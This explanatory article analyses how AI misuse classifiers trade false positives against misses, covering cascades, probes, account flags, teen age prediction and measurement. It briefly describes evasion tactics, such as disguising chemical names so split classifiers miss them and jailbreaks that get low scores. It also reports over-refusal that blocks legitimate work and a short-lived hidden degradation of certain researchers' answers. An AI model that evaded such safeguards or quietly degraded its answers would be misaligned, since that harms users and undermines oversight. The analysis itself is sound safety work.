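| 1 September | Released Fable 5.1 with revised cybersecurity safeguards | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per Claude Code session |

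The August update mainly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Anthropic still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The 60% figure comes from Anthropic's release announcement for Fable 5.1. Kelly's *Claude Fable 5.1* quotes the announcement, which said that users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, "can expect an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session". The Rundown AI's *Fable 5.1 restarts frontier competition with fewer interruptions and new cost tradeoffs* also reports that the comparison is with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Those safeguards presumably included the July classifier, which had increased false alarms, so part of the drop may only have undone that increase.

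Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists an 85% cut in biology interventions alongside the 60% cut. The 85% cut appears to be the same reduction made in August, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that the model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

Safeguards can intervene less often without a narrower safety margin. Anthropic chose what it calls a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks than its predecessors, and its safeguards remained more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. But the company also began to allow all users to search for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where attackers who lack the source code are more likely to look. Some of the 60% must come from this rule change.

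Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards as still strong. It puts more emphasis on vetting, through expanded programmes that give approved organisations access to Mythos.

### Moving the threshold or improving the classifier

A company that reports fewer false alarms may have built a better classifier, or it may have just raised the threshold. The difference is easy to see on a ROC curve, which plots a classifier's recall against its false positive rate at every possible threshold.

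The curve starts in the bottom left corner, where the threshold is highest and the classifier flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the classifier catches more dangerous requests and flags more harmless ones, so the curve moves up and to the right. It ends in the top right corner, where the classifier flags everything. Random guessing would produce a straight line between the two corners. A good classifier's curve rises steeply at first, because the requests with the highest scores are mostly dangerous.

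Changing the threshold moves the service along the same curve, while a better classifier has a higher curve. In the running example, the service has a false positive rate of 0.05% and a recall of 95%. If the company cut the false positive rate to 0.02% only by raising the threshold, recall might fall to 90%. With a better classifier, recall could stay at 95%. Harmless users would see the same improvement either way, so the company would have to measure recall to discover that raising the threshold had let five more dangerous requests through each day.

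Almost all of the ROC curve is irrelevant to a service like this, because even a 1% false positive rate would produce 100,000 false flags a day. A developer choosing between two classifiers should therefore compare their recall at the few false positive rates the service can tolerate. The AUROC averages over the entire curve, so it can rank the worse classifier for the service higher.

Anthropic said the August biology classifier still "generally" caught what it should, which suggests a higher curve but doesn't rule out some loss of recall. The evidence for the September update is more detailed. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially every example in its test of harmful cybersecurity requests. In a sample of real traffic labelled by a language model, they also blocked significantly fewer purely defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's classifiers did.

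High recall and fewer false positives suggest a higher curve. But the classifier gets nearly full marks on this test, so the result can't rule out a small loss on harder requests. The new rule on source code also complicates the comparison, as the rewritten biology rules did in August.

### How cascades reduce false positives

A cascade can achieve a very low false positive rate with two stages that would each be unacceptable alone. Suppose stage one flags 10% of harmless requests and 99% of dangerous ones. Stage two would flag 0.5% of harmless requests and 96% of dangerous ones if it ran on all traffic. The service applies the strict rules only if both stages flag a request.

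1. All 10 million requests go through stage one. It passes on about 1 million harmless requests and 99 of the 100 dangerous ones. The other 9 million get the normal rules.
2. Stage two checks the million or so requests that remain. If its errors are independent of stage one's, it flags 0.5% of the harmless ones, which is 5,000.
3. Stage two also flags 96% of the 99 dangerous requests, which is about 95.

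The result is a false positive rate of 0.05% and a recall of about 95%, the same figures as in the running example. Used alone, stage one would have produced a million false flags a day, and stage two 50,000.

Independence here means that a harmless request flagged by stage one is no more likely than any other harmless request to be flagged by stage two. In practice, both stages may react to the same things, such as the name of a virus or the word "exploit". In the worst case, stage one flags every harmless request that stage two would flag. Stage one then filters out none of stage two's false positives, so the combined false positive rate is 0.5%, ten times the rate under independence, and the service makes 50,000 false flags a day instead of 5,000.

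Correlation has little effect on recall in this example. If the two stages miss different dangerous requests, recall is 95%. If stage two would also miss every dangerous request that stage one misses, recall is 96%. A developer who only checks recall could therefore overlook a tenfold increase in false positives. The developer can find this problem by testing stage two on the harmless requests that stage one passes to it, since its error rate on ordinary traffic is a poor guide to its error rate on those requests.

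Stage two can't catch a dangerous request that stage one lets through, so developers usually set a low threshold for stage one. An early version of the cascade in *Constitutional Classifiers++* used a first-stage threshold that flagged the vast majority of known attacks, for high recall, and a second-stage threshold that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, to limit false positives.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

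The 2025 system checked the user's input with one classifier and the model's output with another. An attacker could exploit this by, for example, telling the model to refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer looked harmless without the question. Sharma and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question and keeps checking as the model writes.

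The exchange classifier was harder to fool but took about 50% more compute to run. To reduce this, the researchers first screened traffic with a classifier about a third of the size, so that only about 10% reached the larger one. In the final version, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe that reads the protected model's activations.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
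|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe needs little extra computation because it reuses activations the model has already computed. In the researchers' illustrative calculation for an open-weight model, a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate language model. The researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger a flag. They also adjusted the training so that the probe wouldn't learn to treat the innocent beginning of a conversation as harmful just because of what came later.

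In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The final score is a weighted average, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. The researchers ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic throughout December 2025, without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of all requests, or fewer than one in 100 of those escalated.

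The original 2025 system had refused 0.38% of production traffic. When the researchers rebuilt its two-classifier design for comparison, the rebuilt version refused just 0.073%, so most of the drop seems to come from changes other than the new design, perhaps in the training data or the thresholds. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the cascade without a probe, though testers found it harder to break.

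The savings in compute are much larger. The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier alone and an eighth as much as the earlier cascade. Here too, the cascade accounts for only part of the saving, because updating the second-stage classifier and the software around it had already cut compute threefold before the researchers added a first stage.

The researchers also found that, on attempted jailbreaks, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. This is a good reason to combine a probe with an external classifier, but the evidence mostly concerns attacks. The false positive rate depends on whether the two also make different mistakes on harmless requests, which is a separate question.

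Anthropic uses the same general design for Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, with a probe on all traffic and a trained language model as the second stage. Users notice those safeguards far more than one would expect from a 0.05% refusal rate. A cascade uses less compute and classifies more accurately, but the developer still has to decide how much to block.

### Google's two-threshold cascade

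In Anthropic's cascade, every request that the probe finds suspicious goes to the second stage. Kramár and colleagues tested a different arrangement for cyberattack prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which the probe can also flag a request by itself. It uses two thresholds:

- Below the lower threshold, the system allows the prompt.
- Above the upper threshold, the system flags it.
- Between the two, a language model decides.

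Using the resource-intensive checks for requests with intermediate probe scores concentrates them where they are most likely to change the decision. A second opinion will rarely change the outcome when the score is very low or very high.

The researchers' chosen probe alone had a weighted test error of 2.64%, against 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, but it cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. A cascade of the two had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The error fell further when the probe deferred about 8% of prompts to Flash. Above the best deferral rate, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse because its wrong answers began to replace correct ones from the probe.

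The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so these results don't establish that the cascade is more accurate than Flash. There is much stronger evidence that it achieves similar accuracy at a small fraction of the cost. Google has since deployed misuse probes for Gemini based on this work.

### How wide the margin should be

The main argument for a wide margin is that successful misuse could harm many people, while someone whose harmless request goes to Opus gets a somewhat worse answer. Anthropic considers a fallback answer far better than an outright refusal, and the less a false positive hurts the user, the lower the threshold should be. False positives are also easier to correct because users complain about them and the company can fix the classifier in a later update. The company may not learn about missed misuse until after the harm.

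Disguised requests are another reason to build a margin for error into the threshold. Anthropic expects sophisticated attackers to present dangerous biology as ordinary research. If they do, a request that looks 99.9% safe based on past traffic may be more dangerous than its score suggests.

The first objection is that fallbacks affect some users much more than others. *Claude Fable 5*, by the security firm CovertSwarm, points out that most office workers would barely notice a fallback rate of 5%, but "for anyone running security work, that 5% is the job."

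Benchmarks give some idea of how much safeguards reduce performance. Kelly reports that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer safeguards, scored 60.9%. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that the 5.1 points were lost to cybersecurity safeguards on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

*Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a similar gap on another test, Agents' Last Exam. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted responses to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier, so the gap is only a rough measure of the harm from diverting them. Fable's combined score of 22.0% implies that the safeguards affected around 15% of the tasks.

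False positives can also reduce safety. If a classifier stops a defender from finding or fixing a vulnerability, an attacker may exploit it later. Suppose one false flag in 1,000 delays a defender, and each delay does a tenth as much harm as a miss. If a miss does as much harm as 10,000 ordinary false flags, the delays add as much harm as all the ordinary inconvenience combined. This doubles the average harm of a false flag, which raises the limit in the cost rule from about 0.01% to 0.02%. If the delays were ten times as common, the limit would rise to about 0.11%. A developer who counts only the annoyance to users will therefore set the threshold too low.

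Users can also leave. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If they move to a service with weaker safeguards, the margin protects less than the developer would estimate from its figures, which include only the traffic that stayed.

On balance, a wide margin is easiest to defend for a new and very capable model, when the developer knows least about how people will misuse it and when flagged users still get a decent answer. It becomes harder to defend as the developer collects data that could separate harmless requests from dangerous ones. Vetting helps by exempting some of the people whom false flags hinder most, such as virologists and penetration testers. It doesn't help much when a programmer wants to know why her own program crashes on certain files, since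 she doesn't think of her work as security research and so has no reason to apply.

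## Following a wrong label through the system

The rule for setting a single threshold uses only two losses, one for a miss and one for a false flag. Many services have more than two tiers, and their mistakes vary more in severity. When the classifier fails to put a dangerous request in the strictest tier, holding the request for an extra check is a much smaller mistake than answering it in full.

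### Loss with several tiers

Let $\pi_i$ be the share of requests that truly belong in tier $i$, and $P(j \mid i)$ the chance that the classifier assigns such a request to tier $j$. Let $L_{ij}$ be the loss from treating a tier-$i$ request under tier $j$'s rules. Then

$$\text{expected loss per request} = \sum_i \sum_j \pi_i \, P(j \mid i)\, L_{ij}$$

A correct assignment has zero loss, so only confusions between tiers contribute.

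Suppose the service in the running example adds a middle tier, where requests wait for an extra check, and refuses everything in the strictest tier. Of the day's 10 million requests, 10,000 belong in the middle tier. The classifier still puts 95 of the 100 most dangerous requests and about 5,000 others in the strictest tier. The losses below are invented and measured in units of the harm from refusing one ordinary request.

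| True tier | Assigned tier | Requests a day | Loss for each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | Ordinary | 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Strictest | Middle | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Middle | Ordinary | 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 |
| Middle | Strictest | 500 | 1 | 500 |
| Ordinary | Middle | 50,000 | 0.1 | 5,000 |
| Ordinary | Strictest | 4,500 | 1 | 4,500 |
| **All mistakes** | | **56,005** | | **53,000** |

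The four dangerous requests that got ordinary treatment account for 75% of the loss. Halving the number of ordinary requests held for a check would prevent 25,000 mistakes a day but reduce the loss by less than 5%. Moving the four dangerous requests into the middle tier would reduce it by 68%. Recall for the strictest tier would still be 95%, so a developer who tracked only that figure wouldn't notice the improvement.

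This result depends on the invented losses. If missing a dangerous request were only a tenth as bad, the same four requests would account for about 25% of the loss, and unnecessary checks would be the largest item.

For each request, the service should choose the tier with the lowest expected loss. With only two tiers, it should refuse any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. With a middle tier, it should start checking at about 1 in 90,000 and refuse only above about 1 in 1,100. These thresholds ignore requests that truly belong in the middle tier. A mild middle tier therefore lets the service refuse fewer harmless requests and check more of the suspicious ones.

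A developer can estimate the shares and error rates from data, but the losses are harder to estimate because a label often affects more than the request that triggered it.

### How one flag affects a conversation

Consider again the programmer whose program crashes on certain files. She asks Claude Opus 5.5 to search the web for the error message, and one result contains code that exploits the same bug. From the design described in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, one can work out what might follow:

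1. The exploit code may trigger a flag, although she didn't type it. Opus 4.8 then answers instead, and she sees a notice.
2. If she goes on to ask about her documentation without switching back, the weaker model answers that too.
3. Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards and may also refuse the request.
4. If she does switch back to Opus 5.5, the exploit code may trigger another flag.

The third step has happened in practice. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own. In one protein design task, Opus 4.8 was already handling every request in place of Fable 5, and it also refused. Every Claude model in the study refused that task, so switching between them couldn't help.

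The false positive rate counts wrongly flagged requests but not the later requests those flags affect. Suppose each false flag in the running example keeps a user on the weaker model for ten more requests. The 5,000 false flags a day then affect 55,000 requests, including the flagged ones. The false positive rate is still 0.05%, but about 0.55% of harmless requests get a weaker answer.

A false flag can also cost the user money. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers block before the model produces any output. These charges apply in the categories where the company reports its lowest false positive rates: biology, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and the development of frontier language models. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. If it blocks an answer partway through, the user pays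 for the part already written and separately for the weaker model's answer.

### How flags add up on an account

Some consequences outlast the conversation. The account-wide checks that OpenAI once described for GPT-5.6 could apply across products, so activity in Codex, the company's coding tool, could slow down requests in ChatGPT, and vice versa. New activity that looked risky could extend the checks, so they might never have ended for someone whose daily work kept triggering flags.

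A label on the account can also change the model's answers, as with the stricter refusal boundary OpenAI built into GPT-6 Astra. If the label is wrong, the model will refuse some legitimate requests it would otherwise have answered. A developer who counts only the classifier's blocks will miss these refusals.

OpenAI doesn't publish the limits at which such measures start, but an invented rule shows how flags accumulate. Suppose a service restricts any account that collects three flags in a month, and a user sends 1,500 harmless requests in that time. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, she can expect 0.75 false flags. If the errors are independent, the chance of three or more is

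$$1 - e^{-0.75}\left(1 + 0.75 + \frac{0.75^2}{2}\right) \approx 4\%$$

If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of a security worker's harmless requests, he can expect 30 false flags. He is almost certain to reach three, probably within the first week.

The first user's chance of at least one restriction in a year depends heavily on how long flags stay on her record. It is about 39% if the count resets each month and above 99% if flags never expire.

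The case for counting flags is that someone planning an attack will probably send several dangerous requests. To see how well this works, suppose the running example's traffic comes from 200,000 users who each send 50 requests a day. The 3,000 dangerous requests a month come from 300 attackers, who send ten each. Nearly all the attackers reach a limit of three flags, and nearly all would reach a limit of six. The harmless accounts restricted along with them vary much more:

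| | Limit of three flags | Limit of six flags |
|---|---|---|
| Every user has a 0.05% false positive rate | 8,100 harmless accounts; 3.6% of restricted accounts are attackers | 26 harmless accounts; 92% are attackers |
| 1% of users have a 2% rate, and the average is still 0.05% | about 4,200 harmless accounts; 7% are attackers | about 2,000 harmless accounts; 13% are attackers |

If errors are spread evenly across users, raising the limit from three to six removes almost all the wrongful restrictions, because very few harmless users are wrongly flagged six times in a month. The higher limit does little for the 2,000 users whose ordinary work resembles an attack. Their flags share a cause, so each new flag provides almost no new evidence against them. A developer who assumes errors are independent will badly overestimate how reliable an account-level label is.

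Pooling users makes the problem worse. A company whose 200 employees each send 1,500 harmless requests a month would get about 150 false flags at the 0.05% rate. That total would exceed almost any limit designed for one person, unless the service measured flags as a share of traffic.

Companies that build on OpenAI's models can reduce this risk by giving each end user a separate identifier. OpenAI can then cut off only the suspicious user, after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, a colleague who has never asked a security question could also lose access to the cybersecurity models, and error rates based on requests would not include that mistake.

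### Teenagers in the adult tier

Under-enforcement is harder to trace because people rarely complain when they get laxer rules than intended. One well-documented case is ChatGPT's age prediction, which OpenAI began rolling out to consumer accounts in January 2026.

According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the age-prediction model uses how long an account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time, and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation. If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT reduces exposure to graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual or romantic roleplay, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting. When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it defaults to the safer rules.

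The stricter tier has since become a separate version of the product. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes study tools, reminders to take breaks, and alerts to parents with linked accounts in some high-risk situations. A teenager in the adult tier misses these features as well as the content limits.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so a 12% error rate would put about 12 million of them under the adult rules. Keegan gives the same percentage in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, but takes it from the same newspaper report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

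The 12 million figure is rough. Teenagers who give their real age go straight into the teen tier, so the number would be lower if the 12% applied only to the rest. OpenAI may also have improved the model since. But even a quarter of 12 million would be 3 million teenagers a week.

The harm from each of these errors depends on what the adult tier allows. OpenAI was planning an "adult mode" with erotic chats, which the same 12% error rate could have opened to millions of teenagers. It postponed the launch indefinitely in March 2026, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems. In the loss formula, the launch would have raised the loss $L_{ij}$ without changing the error rate $P(j \mid i)$. A company that relaxes the rules in one tier should reconsider its classifier's threshold, even if the classifier hasn't changed.

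The opposite error puts adults in teen mode. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that this had happened to some users, who worried about their privacy if they had to prove their age. Minors are much more common among ChatGPT's users than dangerous requests are in the running example. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* gives the company's total as over a billion users a week, so roughly one in ten is under 18. If the system recognised 88% of minors and misclassified 1% of adults (an invented figure), about 91% of the accounts in teen mode would belong to minors, and the other 9 million or so would belong to adults.

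More recent evidence suggests that the system can miss obvious cases. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a test by an institute at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for children. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to adults. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and eventually told ChatGPT repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age, but the accounts stayed in the adult tier.

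The test can't establish a miss rate, because the testers were posing as teenagers and may not have reproduced other signals the predictor uses, such as the age of the account. A week may also be too short for a system that looks at usage over time. But these limitations don't easily explain why the explicit statements didn't change the account's tier. The model writing the replies had the relevant fact, but the system that sets the tier either didn't receive it or gave it too little weight.

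A correct label doesn't guarantee protection either. On accounts registered to teenagers, the testers tried prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its answers before the teen version launched and in 23% afterwards. ChatGPT did refuse sexual roleplay. A teenager classed as an adult loses whatever protection the teen tier adds. Judging by this test, that loss may be large for sexual content and smaller for crisis support.

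OpenAI hasn't disclosed how well it detects teenagers who gave a false age or are logged out, a question Common Sense Media has raised. Campbell (2026) reports in *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety* that Oregon's attorney general sued the company in November 2026 over alleged child safety problems.

### The router for distressed users

Another of OpenAI's classifiers worked on single messages. In September 2025 the company began testing a system that could switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a model designed to handle it with more care. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that each switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025).

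This router applied stricter treatment by switching to a more careful model, which was usually slower. A false positive might mean a longer wait and an unwanted change of tone. If the router missed someone in distress, that person would continue with the default model.

About three months later, OpenAI withdrew automatic routing for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan, but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, relaying a report in WIRED, attributes the decision partly to a fall in daily use caused by reasoning models, which could take minutes to answer. These models also cost OpenAI more to run. The router had also forwarded messages that showed signs of psychological distress, so hundreds of millions of users lost that protection.

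The router's recall fell to zero for the users who lost access to it. OpenAI justified the change by pointing out that the new default model, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored better on safety benchmarks than the previous default. This kind of argument is reasonable, because a missed switch does no harm if the default model responds just as well as the model the router would have chosen. But OpenAI would need to compare GPT-5.2 Instant with that model to show this.

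### Flags in a benchmark

Wrong labels can also mislead people who compare models. Davidovich and colleagues tested how security restrictions affected 12 models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, an earlier version of the command-line test. They ran each task three times at each of three levels of restriction. The providers' own safety systems also flagged 98 trials across five of the models and ended 73 of them.

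The effect of a flag depended on the software around the model. OpenAI's Codex reconnects and retries, so 25 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 43 flagged trials ran to completion, and 23 of those passed. Anthropic's refusals ended all 55 trials in which they appeared. OpenAI's flags also varied between identical attempts at a task, so a single run may give a misleading result.

All the flags were on 16 tasks, including one on breaking a cipher. Some flags may have been correct under the providers' policies, so we can't count them all as classifier errors. Without the added security restrictions, failures caused by flags lowered each model's score by at most 2.2 percentage points. That is small, but the gap between two leading models' scores may well be smaller.

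The 2.2 points don't include the effect of replacing Fable 5 with a weaker model. Opus 4.8 answered 29.9% of the requests in Fable 5's trials. It handled 12.9% of the trials alone, and both models contributed to another 14.7%. The resulting score describes the service a customer gets, but it is a poor measure of what Fable 5 can do. Davidovich and colleagues could report these shares only because their software recorded which model answered each request.

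### Safeguards that users couldn't see

For a few days in June 2026, Fable 5 had safeguards that such a record would not have revealed. They applied to requests for help developing frontier language models. According to Anthropic's launch documentation, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but the safeguards would "limit effectiveness" and users would not be told. The methods included modifying the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, and making small changes to its weights.

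Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. In the running example, 0.03% would be 3,000 requests a day. If the affected organisations sent an average amount of traffic, at least 30% of their requests would get a deliberately worse answer. They probably send more than average, which would lower the share.

Anthropic reversed the decision within days of the launch, after strong criticism from researchers. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as they already did in cybersecurity and biology. It also promised that developers using the API (the interface software uses to send requests to the model) would receive a reason for each refusal.

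In the statement, Anthropic said it hid the safeguards because users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. The company could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly "with very few false positives". It called the decision to hide them "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

The reasoning is plausible, but secrecy removes one of the main ways to check the claim about false positives. A researcher whose request was wrongly flagged would have seen only a bad answer. She might have blamed her prompt or concluded that her idea didn't work, and would have had no reason to report an error. If she was evaluating Fable 5, her published results might also have been wrong.

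Making the safeguards visible didn't satisfy everyone, because some critics objected to the rule itself. Fortune (2026) quotes Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, who argued that the lab with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else have it. Improving the classifier would not answer that objection. Opus 5.5 still has a classifier for a small set of requests about frontier AI work, now with a visible fallback to Opus 5.

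### Notice, retry and appeal

A notice that a classifier has intervened lets users discount a weaker answer, switch models or complain, but it also helps attackers learn what triggers the classifier. Notices work poorly for automated agents because there may be nobody watching. On Anthropic's API, a blocked request returns a normal success code and a reason for stopping, unless the developer has set up a fallback. Software that checks only the success code could treat the task as finished.

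Retrying is the fastest remedy. Anthropic tells users that editing the earlier message often helps, and OpenAI recommends narrowing the request and leaving out unnecessary exploit details or laboratory procedures. But the omitted details may be what the user needed help with, and an attacker can rephrase too. A failed retry might add another flag to the account if the service counts them.

OpenAI also offered GPT-5.6 users a retry on a faster, less capable model that skipped the extra check. The retry suits someone with a simple question, but not someone who chose the stronger model because the task was hard.

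Appeals are slower. A company that loses access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models can ask support to restore it before the seven-day period ends, but this helps only if support replies in time. OpenAI asks users who are repeatedly blocked by mistake for the exact message, the time and, if available, the request's identifier. Clicking the thumbs-down button sends feedback but doesn't immediately lift checks on the account. People who use another company's product built on OpenAI's models may not know whom to contact.

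Appeals also mostly correct errors that make the rules too strict. The programmer may appeal a false flag, but a 15-year-old in the adult tier has little reason to ask for stricter rules, and an attacker has none. Error rates estimated from appeals are therefore biased.

### Proving one's age

An adult in teen mode can verify her age through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a photo of a government ID, or both, depending on the country. OpenAI reports that Persona deletes these within seven days of verification and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age prediction. That limits the loss of privacy, but the user still has to show her face or ID to a company she may not know.

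In January 2026, OpenAI promised that misclassified users would "always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age". By November, only some accounts could use age verification. Adults could verify at any time if an updated prediction had moved them out of the adult tier, but others had to check whether their account was eligible. A temporary fault in the mobile app also showed the option to people who couldn't use it.

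Verification can also be wrong. If a selfie produces only an estimated age, mistakes are most likely near 18, where the rules change. OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account after its owner verifies. This protects adults from being mislabeled again, but if a 16-year-old passes the check, age prediction can no longer catch the mistake. Voluntary verification also doesn't help the millions of minors who may already be in the adult tier.

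### Verified access for specialists

Security workers and biologists need a different remedy, because their requests may look dangerous however they are worded. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a programme that gives approved users fewer restrictions on legitimate work.

OpenAI says that approval applies only to a particular person or service, workspace or project, model and product, and that approval for one level of access doesn't include the more specialised models. A company with a managed workspace can't extend its access to customers, so a firm that checks software for small businesses could use the models itself but couldn't give those businesses access.

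Anthropic runs a similar programme for cybersecurity, but it didn't include the newer Opus 5.5 when the company last described it. Anthropic's life sciences programme is for verified organisations, and OpenAI's biology programme is for researchers at approved organisations. Independent biologists and small groups without a recognised institution find it harder to get access. This matters because the August update to Fable 5 left professional biology largely blocked, and Anthropic named trusted access as the way to open it up.

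Vetting can also produce dangerous errors. If an attacker steals a verified account or passes the identity check, the service applies looser rules to someone who should have the strictest ones. Designs in which a classifier can only narrow permissions don't remove this risk, because the identity check has already widened them. Both companies therefore keep some safeguards for verified users.

In the account example with a limit of six flags, about 2,000 of the 2,300 restricted accounts belonged to harmless users whose work resembled an attack. If 80% of those users got verified access that exempted them from the flag count, about 400 would still be restricted. Attackers would then make up about 43% of restricted accounts instead of 13%, provided that no attackers got verified. The 400 harmless users would probably include students, hobbyists and people like the programmer with the crashing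 program, who could explain each flag but have no credentials to submit.

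## Measuring error rates on real traffic

The running example assumes that 100 requests a day are dangerous and that the classifier catches 95 of them. A company running a real service would know only that its classifier had flagged 5,095 of 10 million requests. To find out how many of the classifier's flags were wrong and how many dangerous requests it missed, someone has to label requests. The choice of which requests to label largely determines what the company can learn.

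### Why misses are hard to find

All the false positives are among the flagged requests, which are a small set. Reviewers who label 500 randomly chosen flags will find about nine or ten dangerous requests, so precision is near 1.9%. The other 98% of flags are false positives, about 5,000 a day, which gives a false positive rate of 0.05%.

When dangerous requests are this rare, the service can estimate its false positive rate with almost no labels, because it flags nearly the same share of all requests (0.051%) as of harmless ones (0.050%). *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a 0.05% refusal rate over a month of production traffic. That figure includes any correct refusals, but it is probably close to the false positive rate.

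The classifier missed five dangerous requests, which are mixed in with almost 10 million harmless ones that it also left unflagged. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged requests has about a 0.5% chance of including any of the five.

Detectors of AI-written text raise the same difficulty. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured false positives on essays submitted before the release of ChatGPT, which were almost certainly written by people. It couldn't estimate how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because the researchers didn't know which later applicants had used AI, just as a safety team doesn't know which users are attackers.

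### The rule of three

Suppose the service labels 10,000 random unflagged requests and finds no misses. It may be tempted to report a miss rate of zero. But if a share $m$ of the unflagged requests are misses, the chance that $n$ random ones include none is $(1-m)^n$. The usual upper limit on $m$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-m)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

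By the rule of three, if a random sample of n unflagged requests contains no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is about 3/n (the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded). With 10,000 labels, up to 0.03% of unflagged requests could be misses, which is about 3,000 a day if 10 million requests go unflagged. If the classifier catches 95 dangerous requests a day, its recall could be as low as 3% (95 out of about 3,095).

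Even a sample of millions of requests may not be enough to show that recall is at least 90%. The service would have to rule out more than about 10 misses a day, which takes around 2.8 million labeled requests with no misses. Since the classifier actually misses five requests a day, a sample that size would probably contain one or two of them.

The rule applies whenever a review finds no cases of the error it is looking for. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) examines language models that check answers for factual errors. Reviewers looked at 25 flags that were false positives according to the reference labels. In 22 of them, the model had found a real error that the label didn't cover, and none of the 25 was a genuine false alarm. Under the rule, the true share of genuine false alarms among such flags could still be as high as 12%.

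### Sampling where misses are likely

Most misses probably have scores just below the threshold, so reviewers can label more requests there. This is stratified sampling. The service divides the unflagged requests into bands by score, labels a random sample from each band, and weights each miss by the number of requests it represents:

$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{m_h}{n_h}$$

Band $h$ contains $N_h$ requests, of which reviewers label $n_h$ and find $m_h$ misses. Suppose that four of the day's five misses are among the 10,000 unflagged requests with the highest scores, and the service splits its 10,000 labels evenly between that band and everything below it:

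| Score band | Unflagged requests | Labelled | Misses found | Each miss counts as | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Everything lower | about 9,985,000 | 5,000 | 0 | about 2,000 | 0 |

The estimate of four is close to the truth, and the reviewers now have two real misses to study. But the upper limit has doubled. With only 5,000 labels in the lower band, by the rule of three, there could be up to 6,000 misses there. If the reviewers had happened to find the one real miss in that band, the estimate would have risen from 4 to about 2,000.

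Reweighting gives an unbiased estimate as long as reviewers sample randomly within every band. To conclude that recall is about 96%, we must also assume that very few dangerous requests get low scores. Successful jailbreaks violate that assumption because they work by getting low scores for dangerous requests.

### Planting known cases

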